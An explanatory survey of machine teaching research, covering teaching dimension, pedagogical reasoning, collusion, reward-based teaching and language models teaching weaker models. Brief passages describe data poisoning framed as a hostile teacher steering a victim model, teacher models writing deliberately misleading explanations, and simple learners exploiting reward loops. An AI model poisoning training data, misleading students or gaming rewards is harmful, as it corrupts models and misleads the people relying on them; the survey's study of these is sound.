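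The conjecture probably holds for some broad families of classes, and Simon proves it for two that are built from networks of points and links. In one, each concept is a point together with some of its neighbours, and in the other, a connected group of points. In both, the recursive teaching dimension is either d or d − 1. The result also matters to an old conjecture outside teaching, that any set of labelled examples can be compressed to about d of them without losing any of the labels. Simon expects progress on either conjecture to help with the other.

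A newer measure, the non-clashing teaching dimension, requires even fewer examples. Its rule is that if the lesson for concept A also fits concept B, the lesson for B must not fit A. In *Non-Clashing Teaching in Graphs*, Bhore, Khazaliya and Mc Inerney (2026) say it needs the fewest examples of any way to teach with a single set of examples under a standard rule against collusion. They study concepts that consist of a point in a network and all its direct neighbours, such as a railway station and the stations one stop away. Five examples per concept are enough for any network, however large, that can be drawn without lines crossing. It is still unknown whether a class's non-clashing dimension can exceed its VC dimension.

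### Teaching one example at a time

So far the student has received all its examples at once, but many students learn from one example at a time. After each example, a program that uses gradient descent moves its parameters a little in the direction that most reduces its error on that example. In iterative machine teaching, the teacher chooses each example to suit the student's current state, aiming to bring the student to the target in as few rounds as possible.

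Suppose the student is again learning a slope of 1, starting from 0, with no penalty this time. Each honest example at position x closes a fraction 0.1 × x² of the gap between the student's slope and the target, where 0.1 is the student's learning rate. At x = 1, each example closes a tenth of the gap, so the student needs 44 examples to get within 0.01 of the target. At x = 3, each example closes nine tenths of the gap, so two are enough. At x = 5, the first example moves the student's slope to 2.5, which is further from the target than where it began. The teacher therefore needs an x large enough to move the student quickly, but not so large that the student overshoots and ends up further away.

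Zhou, Nelakurthi and He (2018), in *Unlearn What You Have Learned*, write out this trade-off for a student with many parameters. If w is the student's current model, w* the target, η the learning rate (no longer the teacher's exchange rate) and v the direction in which the student is about to move away from, then

new squared distance = ‖w − w*‖² + η²‖v‖² − 2η⟨w − w*, v⟩.

The term η²‖v‖² is the squared length of the step, which counts against the example. The term 2η⟨w − w*, v⟩ measures how well the step points towards the target, which counts in the example's favour. In the slope example at x = 5, the two terms are 6.25 and 5, so the squared distance rises from 1 to 2.25.

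Zhou and colleagues wanted to teach crowd workers, people who label images or documents online for small payments, so they gave their simulated student a memory that fades. Each update to the student combines the latest example with earlier ones, whose influence shrinks by a constant factor each round. If the factor is a half, an example from three rounds ago has an eighth of its original influence. An example that pushes the student in the same direction as the ones it remembers makes the update larger, which gives the teacher a reason to vary the examples. In each round, the worker sees an example, guesses its label and then learns the right answer. Zhou and colleagues call their results with real workers promising, but a linear model with one number for memory is a crude description of a person.

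In *Massive Online Teaching to Bounded Learners*, Juba and Williams instead have the teacher broadcast a single sequence of examples to all students, without adapting it to any of them. The sequence is designed to work for every student that has limited memory and always agrees with the examples, whatever algorithm the student uses.

### Why the best lesson is hard to find

Even when a short lesson is known to exist, a teacher may have no practical way to find it. If the student learns by crossing out concepts, each example rules out some rivals of the target, and the teacher wants the fewest examples that together rule out all of them. This is the set cover problem, which is NP-hard. Roughly, this means that no known method always finds the best answer without taking impractically long on some large cases, and most computer scientists think none exists. Zhu and colleagues point out that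 even simple teaching problems contain set cover.

A teacher who doesn't need the shortest possible lesson can build one more easily by repeatedly picking the example that rules out the most remaining rivals. By a standard result about set cover, with 1,000 rivals this takes at most about seven and a half times the minimum number of examples, and it often takes far fewer. For some classes, including the parcel rules, fast methods can find the shortest lesson.

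The newer measures are also hard to compute. Bhore and colleagues show that even deciding whether one example per concept is enough for non-clashing teaching is NP-hard. *A Note on Hardness of Computing Recursive Teaching Dimension* (2023) shows that, if a widely believed assumption about the hardness of certain logic problems is true, computing the recursive teaching dimension takes time of about n^(log n), where n is the size of the class description, and no method can do much better than brute force. This running time grows faster than any fixed power of n but slower than an exponential.

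Knowing the student's algorithm sometimes makes the search easier. A student who fits a bell curve to some numbers may use only their count, sum and sum of squares. Zhu's 2013 method first finds the best values for these totals, which is tractable if the cost term is chosen suitably, and then looks for examples that produce them. If the best totals are three numbers with a sum of 3 and a sum of squares of 5, the teacher can show 0, 1 and 2. Matching the totals is harder in general, and Zhu's method does it only approximately.

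With a large neural network, the teacher usually has no such shortcut. In *Distribution Matching for Machine Teaching*, Cao and Tsang (2021) argue that the usual formula works poorly when the student's parameters are hidden or too numerous to compare with a target. They instead look for a small set of examples that represents the full data well, by repeatedly halving the number they keep. This makes the problem manageable but loses most of what distinguishes teaching from ordinary data selection, because the choice of examples no longer depends much on the student.

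The two-level formula applies to choosing training text for a language model, where the student's algorithm is the whole training run. It also applies to choosing worked examples for a prompt, which a model can often learn from without any change to its parameters. In that case, the teaching cost is the length of the prompt, and the risk is the model's error on new questions. But no simple equation like the ridge formula predicts what a large model will learn from a given set of examples, so the teacher has to treat the model as what Zhu and colleagues call a black box, trying different sets and checking how well it does afterwards. Trying a new prompt takes much less time and computation than trying a new training set. The theorems about teaching dimension help little in either case, because they assume a known list of concepts and a student that reliably rules out the wrong ones.

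### Hostile teachers

Zhu and colleagues formulate data poisoning, such as the attack on the spam filter, as the same two-level problem. The target θ* is now the model the attacker wants the victim to learn, and the cost is the size of the change to the data, because a larger change is easier to notice. The victim runs its usual algorithm, as the student did in the ridge example. There, a false label led the student to the true slope, and the teacher could have led it to any other slope just as precisely by choosing a different label.

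The hardness results offer little protection, because an attacker needs only a poisoned data set that works, not the best possible one. Zhu and colleagues suggest that defenders use the same mathematics to work out which changes would help an attacker most, then direct human analysts to training data that resembles those changes. They also propose modelling attacker and victim as players in a repeated game, so that the learning algorithm can prepare for tampering. The victim in the basic formula can't do this, because it treats every example as ordinary data and doesn't account for why somebody might have chosen it.

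## Students who know they are being taught

A student who knows that a helpful teacher picked the examples can learn from the choice as well as from the examples. If a tourist asks which museums in town are free and the guide names only one, the tourist will probably conclude that the others charge, though the guide never said so. A pedagogical student reasons the same way, assuming that someone chose the examples to teach. A literal student treats the examples as ordinary data and would not infer that the other museums charge.

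Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, model the two sides with a pair of equations:

P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_student(h | d)^α

P_student(h | d) ∝ P_teacher(d | h) × P(h)

Here h is a concept and d is the set of examples. The teacher favours examples that would make the student confident of the right concept, and α (alpha) sets how strongly. At α = 0 the teacher picks at random among the true examples, and with a very large α she picks only the best. Shafto and colleagues fix α at 1, so the teacher picks examples with probability proportional to the confidence they would give the student in the right concept. The student applies Bayes' rule, working out how likely this teacher would be to pick these examples for each possible concept.

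Each equation depends on the solution to the other. One way to solve them is to begin with a literal student, then update the teacher and the student in turn. Suppose two concepts, {a} and {a, b}, are equally likely, and the teacher can show one member of the correct concept. A literal student who sees "a" still assigns {a} a probability of 1/2, because "a" belongs to both concepts. If the student sees "b", it knows the concept is {a, b}.

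If the concept is {a}, the teacher can only show "a". If it is {a, b}, showing "a" would give the student a belief of 1/2 in the right concept, and showing "b" would give it a belief of 1. She chooses in proportion to these beliefs, so she shows "a" a third of the time. A student who knows this and sees "a" reasons that the teacher would show it with probability 1 under {a} but only 1/3 under {a, b}, so its belief in {a} rises to 3/4. That makes "a" an even worse way to teach {a, b}, so the teacher uses it less for that concept in the next round.

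| Round | Chance that the teacher shows "a" when the concept is {a, b} | Student's belief in {a} after seeing "a" |
|---|---|---|
| Start (literal student) | – | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 3/4 |
| 2 | 1/5 | 5/6 |
| 3 | 1/7 | 7/8 |

After n rounds the belief is (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), which approaches certainty but takes ten rounds to pass 95%. The equations describe where the reasoning would end up. Shafto and colleagues don't claim that people go through these rounds in their heads, and people might get there by some shortcut.

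*The Alignment Problem in Curriculum Learning* (Sheller and Shafto, 2024) describes the same calculation as repeatedly rescaling a table whose rows are examples and whose columns are concepts. Rescaling every row to add up to one gives the student's beliefs, rescaling every column gives the teacher's choices, and the two steps alternate. The paper also covers longer lessons, in which the student updates after every example and the teacher can plan ahead. If the teacher only wants to raise the student's belief in the truth, planning infinitely far ahead leads to the same choices as not planning. But in simulations where the teacher gave ten times as much weight to keeping the student away from one false concept, planning a few steps ahead led to worse results on average.

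### Whether people teach and learn this way

Shafto and colleagues tested the model with a game about a hidden rectangle on a board. The teacher marks points, the computer labels each one as inside or outside, and the student has to draw the rectangle. A literal student would need six well-chosen points, two inside and four outside, to be certain of the rectangle. According to the model, a teacher with only two points inside should put them in opposite corners, because a student who expects this will draw the tightest rectangle around them. Points outside should be close to the edge.

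Eighteen students at the University of Louisville acted as teachers, and they chose points much as the model predicts. After adjusting for area, 87% of their inside points were in the corners and 97% of their outside points were near the edge. These students and another 26 people, who had not taught, then acted as learners. When they saw two inside points and were told that a teacher had chosen them, they tended to draw rectangles with the points in the corners. A third group of 29 people, who picked their own points to ask about, showed no such tendency. The third group also saw different points, which makes this comparison somewhat less clear.

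An experiment about line lengths avoids that problem. Participants looked at 27 cards, each with a line on it, and chose three to teach somebody which lengths were typical. Nearly half of them chose one short, one medium and one long line, whereas a random draw would mostly produce medium ones. Shafto and colleagues then showed three cards to each of 84 other people and asked how likely various new lines were to belong to the same category. Some saw cards that a teacher had chosen and others saw random cards. Regardless of which cards they saw, the researchers told some people that a teacher had chosen them and others that they were random. With both kinds of card, people who believed in a teacher accepted a narrower range of lengths, so the difference must come from what they believed about how the cards were chosen.

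The model fits people less well when they have had no practice as teachers. In the rectangle game, people who had taught beforehand showed all three effects the model predicts for learners, while people who had only learned showed two. In a third experiment, about cause and effect, people who had taught showed all four predicted effects, and those who had only learned again showed two. Shafto and colleagues suggest that people who have taught can remember which examples they used for each concept, so they don't have to work it out again. A teacher therefore probably can't count on a new student to draw the full conclusion from her choice of examples.

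Preschoolers draw at least some of this inference, and it can lead them to miss things. Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues, in *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, gave 85 of them a toy made of coloured pipes. One tube squeaked, and a child who explored could also find a light, some musical notes and a mirror. For 25 of the children, the experimenter said she would show how the toy worked, then made it squeak. They found an average of 0.72 of the other three functions. Children found an average of 1.2 if the experimenter seemed to discover the squeak by accident, and 1.15 if nobody demonstrated anything. The squeak corresponds to "a" in the worked example. A helpful teacher who knew of other functions would have shown them, so the children who had a lesson had reason to think there weren't any.

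Another group of children had the same lesson in the same words, but the experimenter then broke off, saying she had forgotten to write something down. These children had no reason to think the lesson was complete, and they found an average of 1.3 functions. This suggests that the children whose lesson wasn't interrupted were not only more interested in what a friendly adult had pointed out, or trying to please her. In a second experiment, children also explored less after overhearing a lesson to another child, but not after overhearing one to an adult. This makes sense if they were reasoning about the teacher's choice, because another child probably knows about as much as they do, while an adult probably knows more.

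Regular expressions, the patterns that programmers use to search text, are more complex than rectangles or squeaky toys. *Pedagogical learning* (2017) studies how people teach them by giving strings that match or don't match. People gave examples in related clusters, and an algorithm that treats each example as an independent draw loses the information in that grouping. The paper includes a proof of concept that adds some of this pedagogical reasoning to an existing learning algorithm.

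### Codes that look like teaching

If a teacher and a student can agree on anything beforehand, teaching becomes trivial. Suppose both have the same numbered list of rules about whole numbers, where rule 1 is "even", rule 2 is "greater than ten" and rule 3 is "a square". They agree that the teacher will show a rule's number to teach that rule, so 3 means "a square". One example is then enough to teach any rule, however long the list. Zhu and colleagues give the general version, in which the i-th item stands for the i-th concept whatever its label, so every such class has a teaching dimension of 1. Theorists call this collusion. The student answers correctly, but someone without the list would learn from the example only that 3 isn't a square.

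Collusion can also satisfy the equations of Shafto and colleagues. Suppose two concepts both contain "a" and "b", so that neither example is evidence for either concept. If the student expects "a" to mean one concept and "b" the other, the teacher does best to follow that code, which makes the student's expectation correct. The reverse code works equally well. Shafto and colleagues acknowledge that the equations can have several solutions, and they choose between them by starting from random sampling. From that start, the two concepts stay at even odds and no code develops. In the {a} and {a, b} case, the odds do shift, because "b" fits only one of the concepts.

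As another safeguard, theorists who count examples usually require that extra true examples not change the student's answer. The number code fails this requirement. To teach rule 3, the teacher shows that 3 is not a square, and she could truthfully add that 2 isn't one either. To teach rule 2, she shows that 2 is not greater than ten, and could add that 3 isn't either. With these additions, the student sees the same two numbers with the same labels in both cases and can't tell which rule is meant. The same requirement implies the earlier condition for non-clashing teaching. If the lesson for concept A fitted B and the lesson for B fitted A, the two lessons together would be true of both concepts, and the student would have to give two answers at once.

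The locker lesson from the previous section obeys the rule, because a student who takes one empty locker to mean that there is no prize will be even surer after seeing more empty lockers. Zhu and colleagues say that collusion has no generally adopted definition, but that recursive teaching is free of it under the strictest definition in the literature. The same is true of preference-based teaching, in which teacher and student share a ranking of the concepts and the teacher only has to rule out those ranked above the target.

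But the teacher and student must both use the same ranking. A literal student who sees one empty locker still has 1,000 possibilities left. The rules against collusion exclude lessons that work purely by convention, but a lesson that follows them can still fail with a student who doesn't know how the teacher chooses.

### Showing a machine what to want

A person who demonstrates a task to a robot is often trying to teach it a goal. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes someone's behaviour and infers which reward function would explain it. But many reward functions explain any given behaviour, including a useless one that rates every outcome the same, so how much the program can learn depends on which behaviour it observes.

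Chuang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners*, summarise an experiment by Ho and colleagues, *Showing versus Doing* (2016). People doing a task took only the steps it required, while people showing somebody how to do it added steps that gave the observer information. For example, a gardener who wants a robot to keep off the flower beds might walk right along the edge of one to make it obvious that she is going round it. Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add that even ordinary programs, which take no account of the teacher's intentions, can learn better from such demonstrations.

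Brown and Niekum also work out which demonstrations a perfect teacher would give. They assume the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the colour of the floor, and count the lesson as a success if the robot ends up behaving as well as the teacher, even if its weights are different. Every step in a demonstration rules out some weights. If the teacher turns left, what follows from turning left must be worth at least as much as what follows from turning right. In one small grid of white and grey cells, a path that avoids the grey cell doesn't always show that grey is worse than white. A path from the top right cell does show this, because the teacher takes a detour to avoid grey.

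Their algorithm, Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), first lists every constraint that the teacher's complete behaviour would place on the weights and removes the redundant ones. It then repeatedly picks the demonstration that covers the most constraints not yet covered, which is again the greedy method for set cover. An older method by Cakmak and Lopes instead tries to shrink the volume of weights that remain possible, which it has to estimate by random sampling.

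On 20 random grids of 81 cells, SCOT used about 17 demonstrated steps per grid, and robots taught this way chose a wrong action in 0.7% of cells. The older method, at its most thorough setting, stopped after about 8 steps, and robots it taught chose wrongly in 19% of cells. It also took nearly three hours per grid, while SCOT took one second. SCOT needs to know the true reward and assumes that the teacher makes no mistakes, so its lessons are a benchmark for human teachers rather than a prediction of how they will teach. Brown and Niekum also used SCOT as a benchmark for robots that choose their own questions, and found that one recent strategy came close to it.

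A demonstration that is perfect for one learner can mislead another with the same goal. *Class Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learners* (Lopes and Melo, 2019) describes two learners who can try for a large reward or settle for a smaller one. The first always reaches the large reward, but the second usually fails on the way and would do better to take the smaller one. Because the right action differs between them, no single demonstration can teach both.

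### When the person is only acting

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed cooperative inverse reinforcement learning in 2016. It treats a person and a robot as partners in a game with a shared score, where only the person knows what earns points. The person's best move is often one that teaches the robot what earns points, even if a different move would be better if she were working alone.

In an example with invented numbers, a farmer wants either a crate of apples or a crate of apples and pears, and the robot considers the two equally likely. She picks one fruit, and the robot fills the crate. The right crate is worth 10 points and the wrong one nothing. An apple from the nearest tree is worth 1 point to her in either case. A pear from the far end of the orchard is worth half a point if she wants pears, because of the walk. Working alone, she would always pick the apple. But if she wants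 pears in the crate, she should fetch the pear, because she loses only half a point on her own fruit and ensures that the robot's crate is worth 10. If the robot expects her to reason like this, it can also conclude from an apple that she doesn't want pears.

Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan object that a robot which expects instruction does worse when the person is only acting. In the orchard, that would be a farmer who takes the nearest apple without thinking about the robot. Suppose that the robot can also ask her what she wants, at a cost of 1 point. A literal robot that sees an apple doesn't know which crate she wants, so it asks. A robot that expects instruction thinks it already knows. Averaged over the farmer's two possible wishes, the scores are:

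| | Farmer instructs | Farmer only acts |
|---|---|---|
| Robot expects instruction | 10.75 | 6 |
| Literal robot | 10.25 | 10 |

A robot that expects instruction gains half a point if it is right and loses 4 points if it is wrong, so it should expect instruction only if it is more than 8/9 sure that the farmer is instructing. This threshold depends heavily on the robot being able to ask. If it could not ask, a literal robot that saw an apple would have to guess, and it would also average 6 points with a farmer who is only acting. The loss in this example therefore comes from misplaced confidence, which stops the robot from asking when it should.

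One reply is that the robot needn't choose between the two assumptions. Shafto and colleagues suggest that a student could estimate α, which measures how helpful a person is, from the examples that person gives. Brown and Niekum's learner, Bayesian Information-Optimal Inverse Reinforcement Learning (BIO-IRL), has a similar parameter, λ (unrelated to the penalty in ridge regression). For each candidate reward function, BIO-IRL compares the informativeness of the actual demonstrations with that of SCOT's best lesson for that reward. The larger the gap, the lower the probability it assigns to that reward function. λ sets how much the gap counts, and at λ = 0 BIO-IRL is an ordinary literal learner.

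In a simulated task of sorting balls into bins, BIO-IRL learned from fewer demonstrations than the literal version. But SCOT had generated those demonstrations, so the learner's assumption about its teacher was exactly right. The experiment shows how much a robot can gain when it correctly expects to be taught, but it doesn't test Milli and Dragan's objection, which is about what happens when that expectation is wrong.

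The robot could also make the assumption true by asking for a demonstration, since people change their behaviour when asked to show a task. It can then draw its stronger conclusions only from what the person does after the request. Zhu and colleagues mention that a student can explain to a human teacher what a good lesson looks like, or give up on a hopeless teacher and choose its own questions.

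Sometimes the student can correct for the teacher's mistake. In the ridge regression example, suppose the teacher wants to teach a slope of 1 and believes the student's penalty is 1, when it is actually 2. She gives the false label 2 at x = 1, and the student learns a slope of 2/3. But if the student knows which penalty she assumed, it can work out that a student with that penalty would have learned a slope of 1. It can then replace her label with 3 and learn the slope she intended. This works only if the student has an accurate model of what the teacher believes about it.

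### Praise and blame

People also teach with rewards, as when they train a dog. A reinforcement learner tries to collect as much reward as it can, but a person who says "good dog" may only mean that the last action was correct. If she gives a robot 1 point for each step forward along a path and takes away half a point for each step back, the robot gains half a point each time it steps forward and back, so it can keep collecting points without reaching the end. Chuang and colleagues report that in a 2019 study by Ho and colleagues, *People Teaching With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, people failed to teach simple reinforcement learners to follow a trail across a grid of nine squares, often because the learners found loops like this.

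Chuang and colleagues had 305 people train simulated dogs on a row of four tiles with a door at the right-hand end. Each dog started on the tile next to the door and had to learn to head for the door from every tile. A dog that goes straight to the door never visits the other tiles, so the best teacher first gets it to walk away by discouraging the move it must eventually learn, then corrects this on the way back. Like the false label in ridge regression, the misleading reward is meant to produce correct behaviour at the end.

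The best teacher always succeeded, in 11 steps on average. People succeeded less often, and took 17 to 19 steps when they succeeded, although the screen showed them the dog's current preferences. Their success rate ranged from 28% of sessions with dogs that cared most about future rewards to 56% with dogs that cared only about the immediate reward. Chuang and colleagues proved that all the kinds of dog were equally easy for a perfect teacher, so the differences came from how well each kind suited the way people teach.

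Some of the dogs were "action signalling" learners, which take praise as a sign that an action was right and don't try to accumulate it. Ho and colleagues had found such learners much easier for people to train than reward-seeking ones. Chuang and colleagues got only 35% with them, significantly worse than the 56% for the short-sighted reward-seekers. One likely reason is that an action-signalling dog is hard to retrain once convinced, and this task required people to undo what they had taught. The two studies also used different tasks and participants. Still, a reward-seeker that ignores future rewards treats feedback as a comment on its latest action, much as an action-signalling dog does, so both studies suggest that people have trouble teaching students that add up future rewards.

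If feedback is communication, a yes-or-no signal may be too narrow for it. Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Teaching is a Process*, showed 34 people videos of two simulated robots at early, middle and late stages of learning, and asked how they would help. The 204 answers included praise and punishment, but also specific corrections, demonstrations, facts about the room or the goal, and deliberately leaving the robot alone. The participants couldn't intervene, so they could only say what they would do, and a single researcher did most of the sorting. Hilpert and colleagues chose this design because, they argue, people who teach a real robot soon adapt their feedback to its quirks, which hides how they would naturally teach.

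Participants also judged the robots by two standards. Sometimes they compared a robot with what the task required, complaining for instance that it failed even to touch the box. At other times they compared it with its own earlier attempts, and were pleased that its aim had improved. By the second standard, they could praise a clumsy push in the first video and criticize the same push in the last. A program that treats the praise as a fixed reward for clumsy pushes would learn the wrong thing.

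## Working out what the student believes

A teacher can misjudge her student, just as a robot can misread praise. How much harm this does depends on the lesson she gives. In the ridge regression example, the teacher who assumed a penalty of 1 when it was really 2 taught a slope of 2/3, which is still closer to the correct slope of 1 than the 1/3 the student would have learned from the true label. But if she had assumed a penalty of 10 when it was really 1, she would have given the label 11 at x = 1, and the student would have learned a slope of 5.5 instead of the 1/2 he would have learned from the true label.

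In general, the student ends up with the target multiplied by (x² + assumed penalty)/(x² + real penalty). If x = 10 and the teacher assumes a penalty of 1 when it is really 2, this factor is about 0.99. A large x therefore keeps the error small when the teacher is unsure of her student's penalty, just as it helped the teacher whose two students had different penalties.

A student that knows which penalty the teacher assumed can correct the lesson, but one that is wrong about her assumption can make its error larger. If the student with a penalty of 2 thinks she assumed 3, it will take her label of 2 to mean a slope of 2/(1 + 3) = 1/2. It would have done better to learn from her example without correcting it.

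### Asking before telling

The teacher can also work out the penalty λ herself. She shows the student the label 2 at x = 1, then asks it to predict the label at that point. If it answers 2/3, she can solve 2/(1 + λ) = 2/3 to get λ = 2. She then only has to show the same example again, because two copies teach this student a slope of 4/(2 + 2) = 1.

The teacher can learn more from some questions than from others. If the student's answers can be off by 0.1 in either direction, its answer at x = 1 lets her narrow the penalty only to between about 1.6 and 2.5. An answer at x = 10 with the same possible error narrows it to between 1.96 and 2.05, because the slope has ten times as much effect on the answer there. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the teacher could choose such questions by active learning, since she is the learner at this stage.

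*AdaTutor* (2026) tests a tutoring program on simulated pupils, such as one who believes that "twice as many" means two more. If the tutor asks for twice 2, this pupil correctly answers 4, which doesn't reveal the mistake. If the tutor asks for twice 5, the pupil answers 7, which is a good clue to what is wrong. The tutor sees only the pupil's replies, but the simulator records what the pupil knows, so researchers can try different tutor replies from the same point in a conversation.

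Wang, Wu and Goodman (2022), in *Know Thy Student*, turned this kind of questioning into a general procedure. The teacher makes a guess about the student, gives the student a lesson that would be ideal if the guess were right, and asks a test question. She then uses the difference between the student's answer and the one she expected to choose a better guess. After five rounds, ridge regression students had very little error. When the teacher instead guessed the student's penalty at random and taught straight away, the error grew with the range of penalties she considered possible.

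When the student was a support vector machine, questioning it made no difference. If two classes are easy to separate, the boundary hardly depends on the student's penalty, so a teacher who guesses the penalty wrong still succeeds. Diagnosing a student is therefore worthwhile only if different students would learn different things from the same lesson.

Wang and colleagues also tried the procedure on student programs that had to find their way to a goal in a grid of rooms. Some students already knew part of the way. The teacher picked squares and asked the student what it would do there, then gave demonstrations starting from squares where the student's answer differed from the teacher's. Students with a teacher needed between 2 and 16,000 times fewer training steps than students exploring alone. This comparison excludes the teacher's own training, which took 5,000 practice runs.

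Two details of these experiments would cause problems with human students. The ridge regression student started afresh with each trial lesson, while a child would remember the earlier ones. The support vector machine reported how far each test item was from its decision boundary. Wang and colleagues found that the teacher learned too little from each answer when the machine reported only "yes" or "no", which is often all a human tutor gets.

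### Tracking a state that nobody can see

Every lesson changes what the student knows, so a teacher who asks all her questions before teaching will soon be relying on outdated answers. Many computer tutors therefore update their estimate of the student's knowledge as they teach. The classic method, Bayesian Knowledge Tracing, dates from 1994 and treats each skill as either mastered or not. Suppose a tutor starts with a 50% estimate that a student can add fractions. Students who have mastered the skill answer correctly 90% of the time, and the others guess correctly 20% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a wrong answer lowers the probability of mastery to about 11%. If the tutor then gives a lesson that works on 30% of the students who need it, the probability rises to about 38%.

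The tutor needs more than this estimate to decide whether to ask another question, give another lesson or move on. Researchers model that decision as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard way of describing decisions that depend on something hidden. *Ask or Tell*, by Osborn Popp and Gureckis, describes teaching in these terms. The hidden state is what the student knows, and the teacher's actions include questions and lessons. She knows how likely each action is to change the state in a given way, how likely each answer is in each state, and how many points each action gains or loses. She can't see the state, so she plans using her probabilities. A question doesn't change what the student knows, but it may be worth losing points to ask it if the answer would change what she does next.

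Osborn Popp and Gureckis tested how people handle this trade-off. Participants had to guide a computer "student" to stack a red, a green and a blue block in a given order. They couldn't see the student's blocks, but knew the blocks were in one of two arrangements. They lost a point for each question or valid instruction. When they finished the round, they gained 10 points if the tower was right and lost 10 if it was wrong.

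Sometimes asking a question wastes a point. Suppose the goal is red on blue on green, and the teacher doesn't know whether the red block is on the green block or the blue one. In both cases she should first have the student put the red block on the table, which leaves the same arrangement. She can reach the goal in three moves without knowing where the red block started.

Beginning with a question was best in five of the ten rounds, according to a planning program that simulated a million possible futures before each action. The 50 participants began with a question 82.6% of the time and, on average, scored lower than the program in every round. But participants in a second experiment adapted their questions to the student. Some had a student that ignored one instruction in five, and they kept asking questions throughout the round. Others had a student that gave a false answer to one question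 in five, and they often asked twice at the start.

People lost points in this game by asking extra questions, but the habit is probably a good one elsewhere. Participants had only two arrangements to choose between and knew exactly what each instruction would do. Teachers of real students rarely know that much, so asking questions is more useful to them.

### When the two see the world differently

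Questions and running estimates help a teacher choose among the possibilities she has thought of, but not if the student divides up the subject in a way she hasn't considered. In that case it might be better to let the student ask the questions.

Yang and Shafto (2017) simulated this choice in *Teaching Versus Active Learning*. A learner had to decide which of two concepts was correct. Each concept was a set of patterns made of two black and two white squares, and some patterns belonged to both concepts. The learner uncovered one hidden pattern a square at a time. In the active learning condition, the learner chose the square it expected to be most informative. In the teaching condition, a teacher who knew the correct concept but not the pattern chose the square.

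When the teacher and learner had the same concepts in mind, teaching was never worse than active learning on average, and at best it was 30% better. Much of the advantage came from patterns that belonged to both concepts. An active learner can uncover all four squares of such a pattern and still not know which concept is right, but a taught learner can often tell because the teacher would have chosen squares differently for the other concept.

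Yang and Shafto then gave the teacher and the learner different concepts without telling either of them. When the learner's concepts were wrong, teaching and active learning did about equally well on average. In some cases, though, teaching left the learner with no belief in the right answer, when active learning would have raised that belief above 80%. This can happen because the learner tries to infer what the teacher means from her choices, and can infer the wrong thing. When the teacher's concepts were wrong, taught learners did 10% to 20% worse during the lesson than learners working on their own, but at most about 10% worse by the end. If the mismatch was small, they finished very slightly ahead.

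Yang and Shafto conclude that teaching is the better choice when nobody knows whether the two parties' concepts match, because it can help a lot and seldom does much harm on average. When a moderate mismatch is known to exist, they favour active learning. Their study was a simulation with no human participants. The active learner always picked the most informative square, which people often fail to do, so active learning may look better than it would in a classroom. The misguided teacher also never noticed that anything was wrong, whereas a real one might have become suspicious after a few odd answers.

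The teacher and student can also disagree about which things are alike. A biology teacher might use a whale as her example of a mammal and a trout as her example of a fish. A pupil who goes by overall appearance then decides that a shark looks more like the whale and calls it a mammal, even though both of the teacher's labels were true. *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Machine Teaching* (Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues, 2024) measures this kind of agreement using the distance between every pair of items, first for the teacher and then for the student. The correlation between the two sets of distances is the teacher and student's representational alignment.

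In the simulations, the items were cells in a grid, and some cells had swapped places in the teacher's version. The teacher labelled one cell from the middle of each category in her grid, and the student gave every other cell the label of its nearest labelled neighbour. A cell that was central in her grid could be in a corner of the student's. Students often learned more from a teacher who made some mistakes but saw nearly the same grid than from a more accurate one who saw a very different grid. If the teacher made too many mistakes, having a similar grid no longer made up for them.

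Sucholutsky and colleagues then had simulated teachers teach 480 people, who saw either a blank grid or a grid of dinosaur pictures. A 0.1 increase in alignment was associated with an increase in accuracy of 2.1 percentage points on the blank grid and 1.4 points on the dinosaur grid. The evidence for both results is modest. They divided each grid into categories in two ways, giving four conditions, and tested only six levels of alignment in each. The correlation was positive in all four conditions but statistically significant in only two. When the categories were columns, many people ignored the nearest label and looked for some other tiling pattern.

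They also report that a teacher who made no mistakes but had an alignment of 0.3 led to about the same accuracy as one who was wrong 40% of the time but had an alignment of 0.8. The result for the second teacher is an estimate, because all participants saw correct labels and the researchers worked out afterwards how mistakes would have changed the results. Students of a teacher who was wrong that often might well have noticed and stopped trusting the labels.

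A teacher can also adapt to how her students see things. In simulated classrooms, teachers who chose examples to suit their students' grids raised the accuracy of some unusual students by up to 10 percentage points. The benefit shrank as the class grew, because one set of examples had to suit a wider range of grids. The teacher needs to know each student's grid to do this, and the simulation gave her that information.

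### Language models as teachers

In *Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?*, Saha, Hase and Bansal (2023) asked whether one language model could teach another. The models they used are now far behind the best. The students answered school maths problems and questions that needed common sense or background facts. The teacher could explain only a fixed share of the questions, so it had to decide where explanations would help most. For maths problems it sent only the first step of the solution, to avoid giving away the answer.

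Saha and colleagues divided the problem into four parts: whether a teacher's explanations help, which questions to explain, how to adapt an explanation to the student, and whether the student then does better on questions that come without explanations. When the teacher picked which questions to explain at random, larger models improved the answers of smaller ones, and more explanations generally led to more correct answers. Explanations written by people helped more than those written by models.

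To better choose which questions to explain, the teacher used a few-shot model of the student, built from a handful of examples in its prompt. The examples showed how the student had answered questions with and without an explanation. From these the teacher predicted how the student would answer each new question with and without one, then ranked the questions by how much an explanation should help. A question where help would raise the student's chance of being right from 30% to 70% ranks above one where it would raise the chance from 80% to 90%. This method beat the others that Saha and colleagues tried. It also let weaker models teach stronger ones, which hadn't worked when the weaker models picked questions at random.

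For the third question, the teacher's prompt contained human explanations that had corrected this student's mistakes. Students did better with the resulting explanations than with those of a teacher whose prompt contained randomly chosen human explanations. This is a very limited student model, because the teacher has examples of what worked before but no description of what the student believes.

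Only the fourth question was about learning gain, since in the others the student could see the teacher's explanation as it answered. For the fourth, the teacher's explained examples were placed in the student's prompt, and the student then answered new questions without further help. It did better than before, so the explanations had taught it something it could use on other questions, at least while they stayed in the prompt. Saha and colleagues also had teachers write deliberately misleading explanations, which lowered students' accuracy to that of random guessing. Because the students adopted whatever explanation they received, this result shows how much harm a teacher can do to a student that never doubts it.

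A teacher's choices may seem to suit a student without showing how the teacher made them. In *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?*, Harootonian, Ho and colleagues (2026) tried to find out how language models make these choices by comparing them with the choices of several simpler, fully specified teachers. Mentalizing means reasoning about what somebody else knows or wants.

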